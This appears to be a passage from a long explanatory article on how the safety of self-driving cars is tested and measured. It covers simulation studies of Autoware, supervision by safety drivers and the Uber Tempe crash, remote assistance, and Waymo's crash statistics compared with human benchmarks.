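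In the second part, Autoware drove laps of a simulated Mcity, the University of Michigan's test track, which has three roundabouts and six junctions with traffic lights. The simulated drivers needed to make mistakes at a realistic rate, but recordings of ordinary traffic contain too few crashes to estimate that rate. The researchers gave each driver a small chance of overlooking one of the six nearest vehicles for a while. They adjusted the chances of different errors until the mix of crashes resembled local records. Without Autoware, the simulated traffic had 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's crash data.

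Over about 3,500 simulated laps, Autoware's estimated crash rate was 3.01 × 10⁻³ per mile, or one crash every 332 miles. The human rate is 3.00 × 10⁻⁶ per mile, or one crash every 333,000 miles, so Autoware crashed about 1,000 times as often. A simulator records every slight contact, while many human crashes go unreported. But if 60% go unreported, as estimated earlier, the human rate would be only 2.5 times the reported rate, which is too little to explain the gap.

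This is strong evidence that this version of Autoware was not ready for city streets. It reveals little about commercial robotaxis, and Liu and colleagues note that the software may not match systems like Waymo's. Autoware is also an easy case for the method, because random simulation could measure a rate of one crash in 332 miles to within 20% in about 33,000 miles. A car as safe as a human driver would crash a thousand times less often, and small errors in the traffic model would matter much more.

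The laps also exposed faults that nobody had designed a test for. At a small roundabout, Autoware changed its path to avoid a vehicle that was edging in, and then got stuck. This happened only when the two vehicles were in particular positions, so a fixed list of scenarios could easily have missed it. The Autoware developers fixed the fault after the researchers reported it. Autoware also stopped in the middle of a junction on a green light because it predicted that a car facing a red light would drive through. The software's manual already listed this limitation.

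### Real cars on a closed track

Track tests use real tyres, brakes and sensors, but each run takes time and the hazards have to be safe to hit. At Mcity, Liu and colleagues used low robotic platforms carrying a dummy car or a dummy child, which a test car can drive over without damage. They tested a Tesla Model 3 with version 12.5.5 of Full Self-Driving, which a human driver has to supervise. The car passed all ten cases, five with a vehicle turning left across its path and five with a child crossing the road away from a pedestrian crossing.

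Autoware had often failed tests of these two competencies in simulation, but the simulated and track tests were too different for a fair comparison. On the track, the Tesla drove at 20 miles an hour on a road with one hazard. Ten passes are also weak evidence of reliability. If the cases were a random sample, a car that failed a quarter of the time would have about a 6% chance of passing all ten. The researchers present the track tests as a demonstration that the method works with real vehicles.

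The group also put Autoware in a real Lincoln and tested it on the empty track among simulated vehicles. In one run, a simulated car ran a red light, and the Lincoln braked but still hit it. The kinds of crash were consistent with those in the full simulation, but this is weaker evidence than agreement on how often crashes happen.

In a much larger test in July 2025, the Chinese car website Dongchedi put 36 cars with driver-assistance systems through 15 hazard scenarios, six on a motorway and nine in the city. No car passed all six motorway scenarios, and two Teslas came closest with five. Staging the same hazards for every car gives buyers a useful comparison, and a failure is hard to dismiss if a driver could reasonably meet the same situation. But if a car attempts each scenario only once, it could easily pass one that it would fail half the time. The organisers also chose the scenarios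 for their danger, so the results cannot show how often the cars would crash in normal use. All 36 cars relied on a driver to catch their errors, and the test did not measure how well drivers would do that.

### Searching for the hardest cases

Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2024), in *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems*, used calculation to choose test cases for four open-source autopilots: Apollo, Autoware, and those that come with the Carla and LGSVL simulators. They reasoned that a car on a long route handles one local situation at a time, such as a merge or a crossing, and that only a few nearby vehicles matter in each.

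They then looked for the point at which it just becomes safe for a cautious car to go. For example, a car waiting to join a main road may have one vehicle approaching from behind and another stopped ahead. It has to wait if the approaching vehicle is too close, or if the stopped vehicle is too near the merge for the car to join and brake in time. The researchers used the car's acceleration and braking to calculate the smallest distances at which merging is safe, and concentrated their tests around those distances. When a car crashed, they could therefore show that a safe alternative had existed.

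| Situation | Test cases | Cases with a defect | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging | 4,687 | 781 (17%) | 781 |
| Changing lanes | 5,967 | 1,282 (21%) | 403 |
| Crossing at a yield sign | 3,622 | 1,819 (50%) | 221 |
| Crossing at traffic lights | 230 | 80 (35%) | 0 |

Of the 14,506 cases, 3,962 showed a defect. The defects included collisions, software failures, blocked roads and breaches of traffic rules, such as stopping inside a junction. Some failures occurred only within a narrow range of conditions. When Autoware approached a merge at 10 metres a second, it crashed if the other vehicle was 90 to 100 metres away. In some of these cases it stopped at the merging point, and the other vehicle had no room to brake.

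Autoware had no defects in the 381 lane-change cases because it required such a large gap that it never changed lanes. A test that checks only for collisions would give a perfect score to a car that never moved, so testers also have to check whether the car makes progress.

Li and colleagues use these results to argue against relying on random simulated mileage. They are not convinced by totals such as the 10 billion simulated miles Waymo had reported by 2019 unless the developer shows how the miles relate to real situations. A dangerous combination of distances and speeds may hardly ever occur for one simulated car but regularly in a large fleet.

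They are right about raw mileage, but importance sampling partly answers the objection because its weights reflect how common each situation is in the traffic model. Their own method can't estimate how often crashes will happen, since a 27% defect rate among deliberately difficult cases cannot be converted into crashes per mile. A developer needs importance sampling to estimate how often the car will fail, and deliberately difficult cases to find where it fails and why.

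### When a pass does not carry over

Every test programme assumes that passing one case is evidence about cases nobody ran. Liu and colleagues assume that a car that passes one case will probably pass similar ones, and their confidence levels depend on this assumption. In the cut-in example, they set the probability of a hidden failure near a passed case to zero.

Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, checked related assumptions on eight open-source autopilots. Five did not meet the assumption that a car that passes a hard case will pass easier ones of the same kind. One autopilot, LMDrive, merged safely ahead of a vehicle 35 metres away. When the researchers added a second vehicle behind the first, which should have made no difference, LMDrive waited instead of merging. Other autopilots passed a case and then failed it when the researchers rotated the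 whole scene on the map, keeping every distance and speed the same.

Another assumption is that a car that completes a manoeuvre could also complete it if restarted from any point along the way. The Carla autopilot crossed a junction safely from a starting speed of 5 metres a second. But when restarted partway through that run, with the same positions and speeds, it accelerated more gently and crashed. Autoware needed 22 metres more to stop when it started at 27.5 metres a second than when it had just slowed to that speed from 30.

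For these autopilots, testers cannot safely skip the easier cases or assume that one successful run covers every moment within it. Li and colleagues recommend designing autopilots to behave consistently, but find it hard to imagine how anyone could guarantee this when one neural network does everything. The results come from open-source software, so commercial systems may not have the same fault, but they show that a developer has to check for consistency before relying on it.

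Testers can also blame a car for crashes it could not have avoided. Li and colleagues cite an analysis of 192 accidents found by a tool called AV-Fuzzer, in which the scripted vehicles were responsible for 151. In another study, the scripted vehicles caused all 1,109 accidents. Such crashes are poor evidence of a fault in the car, but they still belong in an estimate of the overall crash rate if they are weighted by how often real drivers behave that badly.

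### From the simulator to the road

Liu and colleagues attribute the gap between simulation and road mainly to unrealistic sensor data and unrealistic behavior by simulated people. Their Autoware tests removed the first problem by giving the software the true positions of all other vehicles and pedestrians, as did the four-autopilot study. The failures in both studies therefore concern decisions made with perfect information about the surroundings. Neither study could produce a crash caused by overlooking a pedestrian in the dark.

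For the second source, the match between the simulated crash rate and Michigan's offers limited reassurance. The researchers had adjusted the simulated drivers' errors to fit crash records, so some agreement was inevitable. They had no real data on traffic density, speeds or waiting times to compare with the simulator's. The crash records also describe people driving among other people, who may react differently to an automated car. When a vehicle cut in, Autoware over-reacted on 81% of runs, but these counted as passes because Autoware hit nothing. On a real street, a driver behind might not expect such hard braking and could run into the car.

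Most tests also leave out interactions between automated cars. They place one such car among vehicles that follow a script or a simple model. *Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles* (Cavaleri, Gambi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an automated car avoids a scripted vehicle. When a second automated car replaces the scripted vehicle, with the same start and destination, the two cars adjust to each other and collide. Such encounters become more common as fleets grow, but a traffic model based on past human driving contains none of them.

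Even the simulated car may be unrealistic. Li and colleagues found that some open-source autopilots assumed stronger acceleration or braking than a real vehicle can achieve. That makes difficult situations easier to escape, so passing a simulated test may be weak evidence that the car would cope on the road.

### Generated worlds

A world model is a neural network that learns from recordings how scenes develop and then generates new ones. Used as a simulator, it can generate the car's sensor data and change the scene in response to the car's actions. This could help test perception, which the tests above left out, and situations that nobody has recorded. In February 2026 Waymo announced the Waymo World Model, which builds on Google DeepMind's Genie 3 and generates camera and lidar data. Waymo's examples include a tornado and an elephant on the road.

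A generated scene may look convincing without being what the tester asked for. *WM-Cov*, which also proposes the coverage score described earlier, examines this with a simulator called DriveArena. The researchers requested 360 runs under conditions such as fog at dawn or a lane closed by roadworks, and only 304 finished. Runs of 5 seconds finished 97% of the time and runs of 7.5 seconds 72%, and even the longer runs would hardly cover a turn at a busy junction. The study did not assess how lifelike the images were, so the completed runs may not have been realistic.

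The researchers also sorted 1,219 dangerous-looking events from TeraSim, the conventional simulator that Liu and colleagues used for Autoware. They classed 690 as artefacts, meaning that the simulator caused them, not the driving. A car might make an emergency stop because two pieces of the map did not connect. The artefacts seem to have been among the 989 cases of hard braking, since the number of valid failures equals the number of collisions, 230. The finding therefore does not undermine the Autoware crash count, but counting every emergency stop as a safety failure would greatly overstate the number of failures.

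Sorting events like this takes judgment. When the researchers compared labels on a sample of 141 events, they agreed exactly on only 41%. Most of their disagreements were about which failures were duplicates, but they identified the artefacts reliably.

For ordinary traffic, a developer can test a world model against recordings left out of its training data. They can compare how often simulated and real drivers brake and how closely they pass, and check whether the car's software detects the same objects in real and generated images. No such direct comparison is possible for an event that nobody has recorded. A generated elephant, for example, may have the right shape but move unlike a real elephant or reflect lidar pulses as a wall would.

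A world model can simulate an elephant in the road, and if the car fails to stop for it, engineers have found a fault they can repair. The repair may also help with horses and fallen trees. But to include the failure in a crash rate, engineers need to know how often elephants stand in the road, because importance sampling weights each result by that frequency. The world model doesn't provide it, no matter how realistic the simulated elephants are or how many it generates.

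## Why people were kept in charge, and how well supervision worked

Developers could put unverified cars on city streets because they relied on safety drivers, trained people who sit in the vehicle, watch the system and take over when it errs. A safety driver can stop for an elephant in the road without knowing how often elephants appear there, and even if no one included them in a list of scenarios. The driver only has to notice that the car is about to do something dangerous and take over in time.

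Human supervision helps because software often fails where people do well. Henry Liu, who leads the Mcity test centre in Michigan, has estimated that about 95% of accidents and disengagements (switches from automated to human control during testing) happen in situations that are routine for a human driver.

Suppose a system makes a dangerous error every 10,000 miles on average, and its safety driver misses one error in 1,000. The car then causes harm once every 10 million miles (10,000 × 1,000), although neither the software nor the driver has to be nearly that reliable alone. But the result depends equally on both, and the driver may pay less attention as the software improves.

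| Average distance between dangerous errors | Errors the safety driver misses | Average distance between harmful events |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 miles | 1 in 1,000 | 10 million miles |
| 100,000 miles | 1 in 1,000 | 100 million miles |
| 100,000 miles | 1 in 100 | 10 million miles |
| 100,000 miles | 1 in 20 | 2 million miles |

The software in the third row is ten times better than in the first, but the car is no safer. In the last row, better software has made the car five times as dangerous. Driving 10,000 miles at 25 miles an hour takes 400 hours, so the first safety driver sees a dangerous error about once every ten working weeks. With the better software, the driver sees one about every two years.

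The multiplication also assumes that the safety driver is equally likely to miss every error. Suppose 1 in 100 errors happens in glare or darkness, and the safety driver misses half of those. The overall share missed rises to about 1 in 170, and the figure in the first row falls from 10 million miles to 1.7 million.

A developer also cannot easily check the figure of 1 in 1,000. By the rule of three used earlier for deaths, drivers would have to catch about 3,000 dangerous errors without missing one, which would take about 30 million miles of driving. Planting errors on a test track would be quicker, but a driver who knows that errors are coming will watch more carefully.

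### From safety drivers to empty seats

Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, started testing on public roads in 2009. According to *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020), Waymo's cars had driven more than 20 million miles by 2020, most of them with a trained operator in the driver's seat. The company made its first driverless trip on public roads in 2015. In 2020 it was still giving only 50 to 200 driverless rides a week.

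California turned this gradual approach into a sequence of permits, which Chen and Shladover (2024) describe in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*. A company first tests with a trained safety driver constantly supervising the car. It can then apply to test with remote supervision and nobody in the driver's seat, and finally to run a commercial service. In June 2025, 30 companies had permission to test with a safety driver, 6 to test without one and 3 to deploy, according to *Conceptual Safety-Focused AV Permitting Framework*, a proposal from the San Francisco County Transportation Authority.

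The few that reached the last stage have grown quickly. By March 2026, passengers in more than 20 cities worldwide could pay for a ride without a safety driver (Salvador, 2026, *Driverless taxis still need workers, and that may shape robotaxi economics*). Waymo alone completed 1.53 million driverless rides in California in September 2026 (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

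### The death of Elaine Herzberg

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car with a safety driver aboard killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. It was the first recorded case of a self-driving car killing a pedestrian. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the crash from the car's recordings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (NTSB, 2019).

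The car, a Volvo fitted with Uber's driving system, was travelling at about 44 miles an hour. It detected Herzberg from about 350 feet away and could have stopped in about 70 feet.

| Seconds before impact | How the software classified her | What the software predicted or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary, then travelling along the next lane |
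| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Stationary and travelling along the next lane by turns |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, then travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane, so it planned to steer round her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path, with no room left to steer round |

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her previous positions and treated her as a new object, so it never tracked her as a single object moving steadily across the road. Uber's engineers had also not designed the software to allow for pedestrians intending to cross away from a crosswalk, although the company trained its safety drivers to expect this and its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times.

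When the software identified an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, it held off braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because false alarms might otherwise make the car brake hard unnecessarily. The delay was meant to give the safety driver time to act, but the car didn't alert her when the delay began. After that second, the software could no longer avoid the crash within its braking limits, and Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to soften an impact. With 0.2 seconds left, it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually. The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles an hour.

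The safety driver was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down towards it six seconds before the crash and looked up about one second before it. She turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact and braked 0.7 seconds after. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start responding in time to prevent the crash.

The driver looked down repeatedly that evening, for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. A dangerous error at a random moment would therefore have had about a one-in-three chance of starting while her eyes were off the road. On an earlier lap, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds straight on the same stretch of road. She had completed the route 73 times in automated mode, and nobody had ever reprimanded her.

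Uber had removed two other protections. The Volvo came with its own collision warning and automatic braking, which Uber switched off during automated driving, partly because the two sets of radars could interfere. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements, assuming its sensors worked perfectly. The car's braking system avoided hitting her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles an hour in the other three. Uber had also stopped putting a second person in each car about five months before the crash. That person's main job was to record unusual events, but they could also have spotted a pedestrian or told the driver to put the phone away.

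The company had no safety division and no formal safety plan. It had a camera pointing at every safety driver but rarely reviewed the video. Its checks between April 2017 and February 2018 caught 18 drivers breaking the phone policy. With so few checks, the true number could have been much higher.

The NTSB named the driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight as contributing factors. The driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. Prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber. But Uber's choices also mattered a great deal, because its software left emergencies to the driver and the company had done little to make sure she was watching. When Uber resumed testing nine months later, it put two people in each car, monitored their attention in real time and kept the Volvo's emergency braking on.

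### How well people watch

The NTSB called the driver's behaviour a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people check an automated system too little, usually because it rarely fails. It cited research on air traffic control, aviation and industrial monitoring, and concluded that people are very poor at watching for automation failures. They do worse when failures are rare, as in the lower rows of the first table.

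Long before anyone tested a self-driving car, laboratory experiments had shown that people get worse at noticing occasional signals during a long watch. Mackworth (1948), in *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search*, had people watch a pointer that moved one step a second round a blank dial and report when it jumped two steps, which happened about 12 times in each half-hour. They missed about 16% of the jumps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter in each of the next three. Uber's safety drivers could go up to four and a half hours before a compulsory break.

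In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had volunteers steer and manage fuel in a simple flight simulation while an automated system monitored the engines. When the system's reliability stayed constant, the volunteers caught about a third of its failures. When its reliability alternated between high and low, they caught about four-fifths. Volunteers who only had to watch the engines performed much better, so the other tasks were part of the problem. That supports the NTSB's criticism of Uber for giving one person both jobs.

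A driver who notices a problem must still take back control. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, asked 26 people to do this in a simulated car travelling at 70 miles an hour. The median time was about 4.6 seconds after the request, or about 6.1 seconds when drivers had been reading. The slowest driver took more than 25 seconds. At the speed of the Uber car, a vehicle travels nearly 300 feet in 4.6 seconds.

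None of these experiments measured the share of errors that a real safety driver misses. The takeover study involved no hazard, so the drivers had no reason to hurry, and a safety driver with hands near the wheel should be quicker. But the people watching the pointer had a signal every two or three minutes, while a safety driver may wait weeks for one. A miss rate as low as 1 in 1,000 therefore needs separate evidence, and nothing in this research suggests that people reach it without help such as attention monitoring and frequent breaks.

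### What a disengagement report counts

California required companies testing cars to report their mileage, crashes and disengagements. The state wanted to know how often the system could not continue driving. Chen and Shladover explain that the requirement was too loosely worded to produce uniform or complete reports. Journalists and companies still often ranked the cars by miles per disengagement.

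Suppose two companies' cars each make a dangerous error every 10,000 miles. One company tells its safety drivers to take over whenever they have any doubt, and they do so ten times in that distance. The other tells them to wait until a crash looks likely, and they take over once. The second company's record looks ten times better, although its cars are probably more dangerous because its drivers leave themselves less time to react. A company can also improve its record by moving to quieter streets.

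The disengagement count leaves out the errors that matter most, because a safety driver who misses an error does not take over. It does include takeovers that come too late. In Tempe, the driver turned the wheel and switched the system off 0.02 seconds before impact, which was technically a disengagement. Chen and Shladover examined 145 crashes of supervised cars in San Francisco and found that the system had been switched off just before the crash in 26 of them.

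Individual disengagements are much more useful to engineers than the total. In a study reviewed by Chen and Shladover, Song and colleagues found that 68% of the disengagements they studied came in situations that would otherwise have led to an imminent collision. Each of those points to a fault worth repairing. But companies stop reporting disengagements when they move from testing to commercial service, so the reports contain little information about the most advanced cars. California's reported test mileage fell from 9.1 million in 2023 to 4.5 million in 2024, which SFCTA attributes mainly to Waymo's move to commercial service.

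### San Francisco with and without safety drivers

Crashes are a better measure than disengagements. Chen and Shladover used reports to state and federal regulators to compare the crash rates of supervised, driverless and ordinary ride-hail cars in San Francisco, where all three drove on the same streets. The driverless cars belonged to Waymo and to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary that has since closed.

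| Cars in San Francisco | Miles | Crashes | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber with human drivers, 2020 | 139 million | 2,158 | 15.5 |
| Automated with safety drivers, 2020–2022 | 9.2 million | 145 | 15.7 |
| Waymo driverless, 2022–2023 | 995,000 | 14 | 14.1 |
| Cruise driverless, unpaid rides, 2022–2023 | 461,000 | 27 | 58.6 |
| Cruise driverless, paid rides, 2022–2023 | 266,000 | 17 | 63.9 |

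The supervised cars crashed about as often as Uber's drivers, but their crashes were less likely to cause a reported injury. They had 2.5 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.7 for Uber. The real gap may be smaller, because injuries to people outside the automated cars were often missing from the reports. About half of the automated cars' crashes happened while the car was standing still.

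Waymo's 14 crashes are too few to establish a difference, because they are consistent with an underlying rate anywhere between about 8 and 24 per million miles. Chance does not explain Cruise's 44 crashes, since cars with Uber's rate would have had about 11 over the same distance. Companies had to report every driverless crash, while Uber's drivers may not have reported minor ones. This could explain part of the gap between Cruise and Uber, but not the gap between Cruise and Waymo, because both had to report every crash.

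The human benchmark is also very uncertain. The ride-hail study that Jäger and colleagues used found a crash every 15,400 miles, or 65 per million, which would make Cruise's cars about average. Chen and Shladover think that study may have counted some crashes twice. Even so, two studies of ride-hail drivers in one city differ by a factor of four, so a company can look safe or dangerous depending on which it chooses. Larger comparisons have since become possible. One of them, IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (July 2026), put Waymo's crash rate in San Francisco 35% below that of human drivers.

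Safety drivers may have made a difference that the table does not show, because any crashes they prevented left no crash reports. The supervised rate therefore reflects the car and the driver together. The supervised group also included immature systems that nobody would have allowed to drive unsupervised. To measure what the safety drivers contributed, researchers would need to run the same software on the same streets without them, which supervision was meant to avoid.

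### Help from a distance

Driverless services still employ people to help their cars, but in a different job called remote assistance, in which a person elsewhere gives a driverless vehicle advice or instructions. Waymo explains in *Advice, not control* (2026) that its agents do not watch the cars continuously. They respond when a car requests information, and the car can reject their advice.

As of 17 February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote agents on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. About half were in Arizona and Michigan and half in the Philippines, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). The fleet has since grown by half, to the 4,488 vehicles in a recall that Rivers (2026) describes in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, so the ratio may have changed. In China,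 the robotaxi company Pony.ai had one remote operator for every 20 cars in early 2025, after regulators relaxed a requirement of about one for every three.

Waymo's ratio of remote agents to cars rules out constant remote driving, but it doesn't show how often the cars ask for help. Human Progress, a website that covers technological progress, argues that the ratio proves the cars handle the vast majority of situations without asking. But 70 agents working round the clock provide about 700,000 minutes a week, enough for a request lasting well over a minute on each of the roughly 400,000 rides Waymo was giving a week. Only the number of requests could settle the question, and nobody outside the companies knows that number. Senator Edward J. Markey's office asked seven American companies how often their remote staff intervene, and all seven refused to answer (*Remote Back Seat Operators*, 2026).

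Remote assistance cannot replace the safety driver in the calculation above. A safety driver can catch an error that the software has not detected, but a remote agent learns of a problem only if the car requests help. In Tempe, Uber's software did not detect an emergency until 1.2 seconds before impact, far too late for a remote agent to read a request and reply. A driverless car has no backup outside its own systems for sudden errors like that one, so its software must be safe enough without one.

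Remote staff can also add errors. Markey's office cites an NTSB investigation in which a Waymo car illegally passed a stopped school bus after relying on incorrect information from a remote agent. The car can reject bad advice, but that helps only if its assessment of the situation is better than the agent's, and it may have requested help because its own assessment was inadequate. Delay matters less when the car is stationary. Waymo's typical one-way delay is 150 milliseconds to its American centres and 250 to those abroad. A car moving at 25 miles an hour travels between 5 and 10 feet in that time.

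Some companies allow more direct control. According to Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026), Waymo told Congress that certain American staff could prompt a stopped car to creep forward at 2 miles an hour, but had done so only in training. Tesla told Markey that its remote staff can take over a car and drive it at up to 10 miles an hour.

### Tesla's monitors

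Tesla kept people in its robotaxis for longer. When it opened its service in Austin in June 2025, an employee sat in the front passenger seat as a safety monitor. A monitor in that seat can stop the car but not steer it, so they can prevent fewer kinds of crash than a safety driver. In January 2026, Tesla began giving some rides in Austin with no employee in the car, while monitors stayed in other cars.

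Tesla plans to develop its robotaxis from Full Self-Driving, the supervised system in its customers' cars. Lambert (2026) reports in *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving* that Waymo, without naming Tesla, called this kind of approach a "false summit" in August 2026. Waymo is a competitor, but the arithmetic supports its point. A car that causes harm every 10 million miles with an attentive driver may do so every 10,000 miles alone. Its software would then have to improve a thousandfold for the car to be as safe without the driver. Millions of supervised miles can help engineers find errors to repair, but a low crash rate over those miles does not show how close the software is to driving safely alone.

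### What still needs a person in late 2026

Waymo no longer needs anyone to watch the road on most trips in the cities it serves, but it still needs people when a car cannot work out how to proceed, which happens regularly. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) describes cars in 15 American cities repeatedly meeting situations they have no script for. Roadworks and police officers directing traffic remain difficult. Sataua's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports that Waymo paused driverless freeway rides across the country in November 2026 after repeated incidents in construction zones. The recall later that month covered cars that had entered closed freeway lanes or failed to stay stopped when police signalled.

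After a collision, a specially trained team in the United States talks to the police and arranges towing. The Star's *Robotaxi riders are falling asleep, sparking frantic 911 calls* (2026) describes a passenger who dozed off in a robotaxi and woke to find Los Angeles firefighters opening the door and asking if he was all right. A taxi driver could have woken him. Depot workers clean the cars, sometimes removing human faeces (Reist, 2026, *Cleaning Up Poop*).

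## What the crash records of driverless fleets show

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million "rider-only" miles, on public roads with no human driver in the vehicle. Almost 90% of those miles were in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles, and the rest were in Austin and Atlanta. Waymo publishes the number of crashes its cars have had, alongside an estimate of how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. Both figures include crashes that somebody else caused.

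| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or worse | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Injury crash with a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Injury crash with a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Injury crash with a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |

The counts in the first three rows follow from the percentages and differences that Waymo publishes (55 fewer serious crashes, for example).

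The difference is greatest at junctions, where human drivers would have had about 404 injury crashes with other vehicles and Waymo had 15. Waymo had 88 rear-end injury crashes, only 48% fewer than the 169 expected with human drivers, and these make up nearly half of its injury crashes. A careful car can avoid hitting the vehicle in front but has less influence over whether it is hit from behind.

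### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

Waymo takes its crash counts from the reports that companies must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. The figures for human drivers come from police crash records and state estimates of miles driven. Waymo counts only passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates, and leaves out freeways.

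The comparison counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. If two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had one in 100. A robotaxi that collides with somebody else's car after 100 miles has the same crash rate as each of them. American crashes involve 1.8 vehicles on average, so comparing a robotaxi's rate with human crashes per mile would make it look almost twice as dangerous as it is.

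Waymo also adjusts the human crash rate to match where its cars drive. Suppose human drivers have six crashes per million miles downtown and two in the suburbs, and do a quarter of their driving downtown, so their average is three. If robotaxis do three-quarters of their driving downtown, human drivers on the same mix of streets would average five. Waymo makes this calculation with small map cells.

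Finally, Waymo adjusts its benchmark for injury crashes that people never report to the police, which NHTSA estimates at 32% of the total. By that estimate, police records contain 68 of every 100 injury crashes, so correcting for the rest raises the benchmark by 47%. Without this correction, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. The 32% is a national estimate, and reporting may differ between cities. Waymo makes no such correction for airbag or serious-injury crashes, although some of those probably go unreported too.

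### How precise the figures are

For crash rates, Waymo uses an exact Poisson interval, the range of average rates that could plausibly have produced the observed count. Three serious crashes are consistent with a long-run average of between 0.6 and 8.8 crashes over the same distance.

Waymo puts limits on the percentage reduction by pooling its crashes with the human ones. If both groups had the same crash rate, the chance that any crash in the pool was Waymo's would equal Waymo's share of the miles. A Clopper–Pearson interval then gives the range of rate differences consistent with the actual split. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from Waymo's data, because the human data cover so many miles. The reduction is between about 85% and 99% for serious crashes and between about 79% and 85% for all injury crashes, though the injury range leaves out the uncertainty in the 32%.

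Pending cases could also change the serious-injury figure. Waymo uses the police report to decide whether a crash counts as a serious-injury crash, and marks the case "unknown" until it has the report. If three more crashes turned out to be serious, the reduction would fall from 95% to 90%.

### Deaths

Waymo does not publish a separate figure for fatal crashes. It says its cars have not driven far enough for the result to be statistically significant. News reports describe at least three fatal crashes involving its driverless cars by December 2026.

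In January 2025, a speeding vehicle in San Francisco hit a line of cars at a traffic light, killing a passenger in one of them and a dog. An empty Waymo was among the six vehicles struck. NBC Bay Area's Shaban reported that this was the first fatal collision in the United States involving a car with nobody in the driver's seat. Boing Boing's *Waymo autonomous vehicle involved in fatal accident in Tempe, Arizona* (2025) describes the second crash, which happened that September. According to the company, a motorcyclist ran into the back of an empty Waymo that was yielding to a pedestrian. Another vehicle then hit the motorcyclist and fled.

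The third was in Dallas in August 2026. FOX 4's *Pedestrian struck by 2 vehicles, including Waymo* reports that a car hit a man crossing the street and pushed him into an oncoming Waymo. This Waymo was empty too, according to Alvarez (2026), in *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)*. None of these accounts blames the Waymo. The Dallas crash falls outside the 271.3 million miles because it happened after June and in a city the published record does not cover.

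At more than 4 million miles a week, the fleet would have passed RAND's 275 million miles in early July. But with two deaths, the required distance rises to 578 million miles. At the death rate RAND used, human drivers would have a 43% chance of two or fewer deaths in 271.3 million miles.

RAND counted people killed per mile. Since Waymo's cars did not cause these crashes, a fairer comparison is with human-driven vehicles involved in fatal crashes, regardless of fault. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) counted 4,895 such vehicles in 222 billion miles on non-freeway roads in the areas where Waymo operated. At that rate, about six human-driven vehicles would be involved in fatal crashes over 271.3 million miles, and the chance of two or fewer would be about 6%.

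Two crashes instead of six is encouraging, but Waymo's true rate could be anywhere from 96% below the human rate to about 20% above it. The benchmark also doesn't adjust for the streets the cars used, and any fatal crash missing from the news reports would weaken the result.

The 95% reduction in serious injuries does not show that deaths fell by the same amount, because it rests on only three Waymo crashes. Both fatal crashes meet Waymo's definition of "serious injury or worse", so they should be two of those three. Among human drivers, about six in 58 such crashes would be fatal. Three crashes are also far too few to conclude that Waymo's serious crashes are unusually deadly.

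Waymo has other reasons to expect fewer deaths. Its cars don't speed, drink or look at a phone. The company also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulated them with its software in place of each driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results depend on how realistic the simulation is. On the road, Waymo has shown a large reduction in injuries, including serious ones, but not yet a reduction in deaths.

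### What the totals leave out

Waymo chooses where and when its cars drive. It can adjust the benchmark for location but not for time of day, because the human mileage figures are annual averages. This could make Waymo look worse, since crash rates are higher late at night, and 41% of its crashes in Teoh and colleagues' study happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes. It could also make Waymo look better, because if the company stops its service during a storm, the benchmark still includes people who crashed in that storm. None of the five areas gets much snow.

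The benchmark covers only surface streets because Waymo has driven too few freeway miles for a comparison. The crash record therefore offers little evidence about the freeway service that Waymo paused in November 2026.

The totals also combine every version of the software. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026), a paper on insuring automated cars, treats each release as a sudden change in the risk. But Waymo has driven more than half of its total miles since September 2025, so old versions do not dominate the record.

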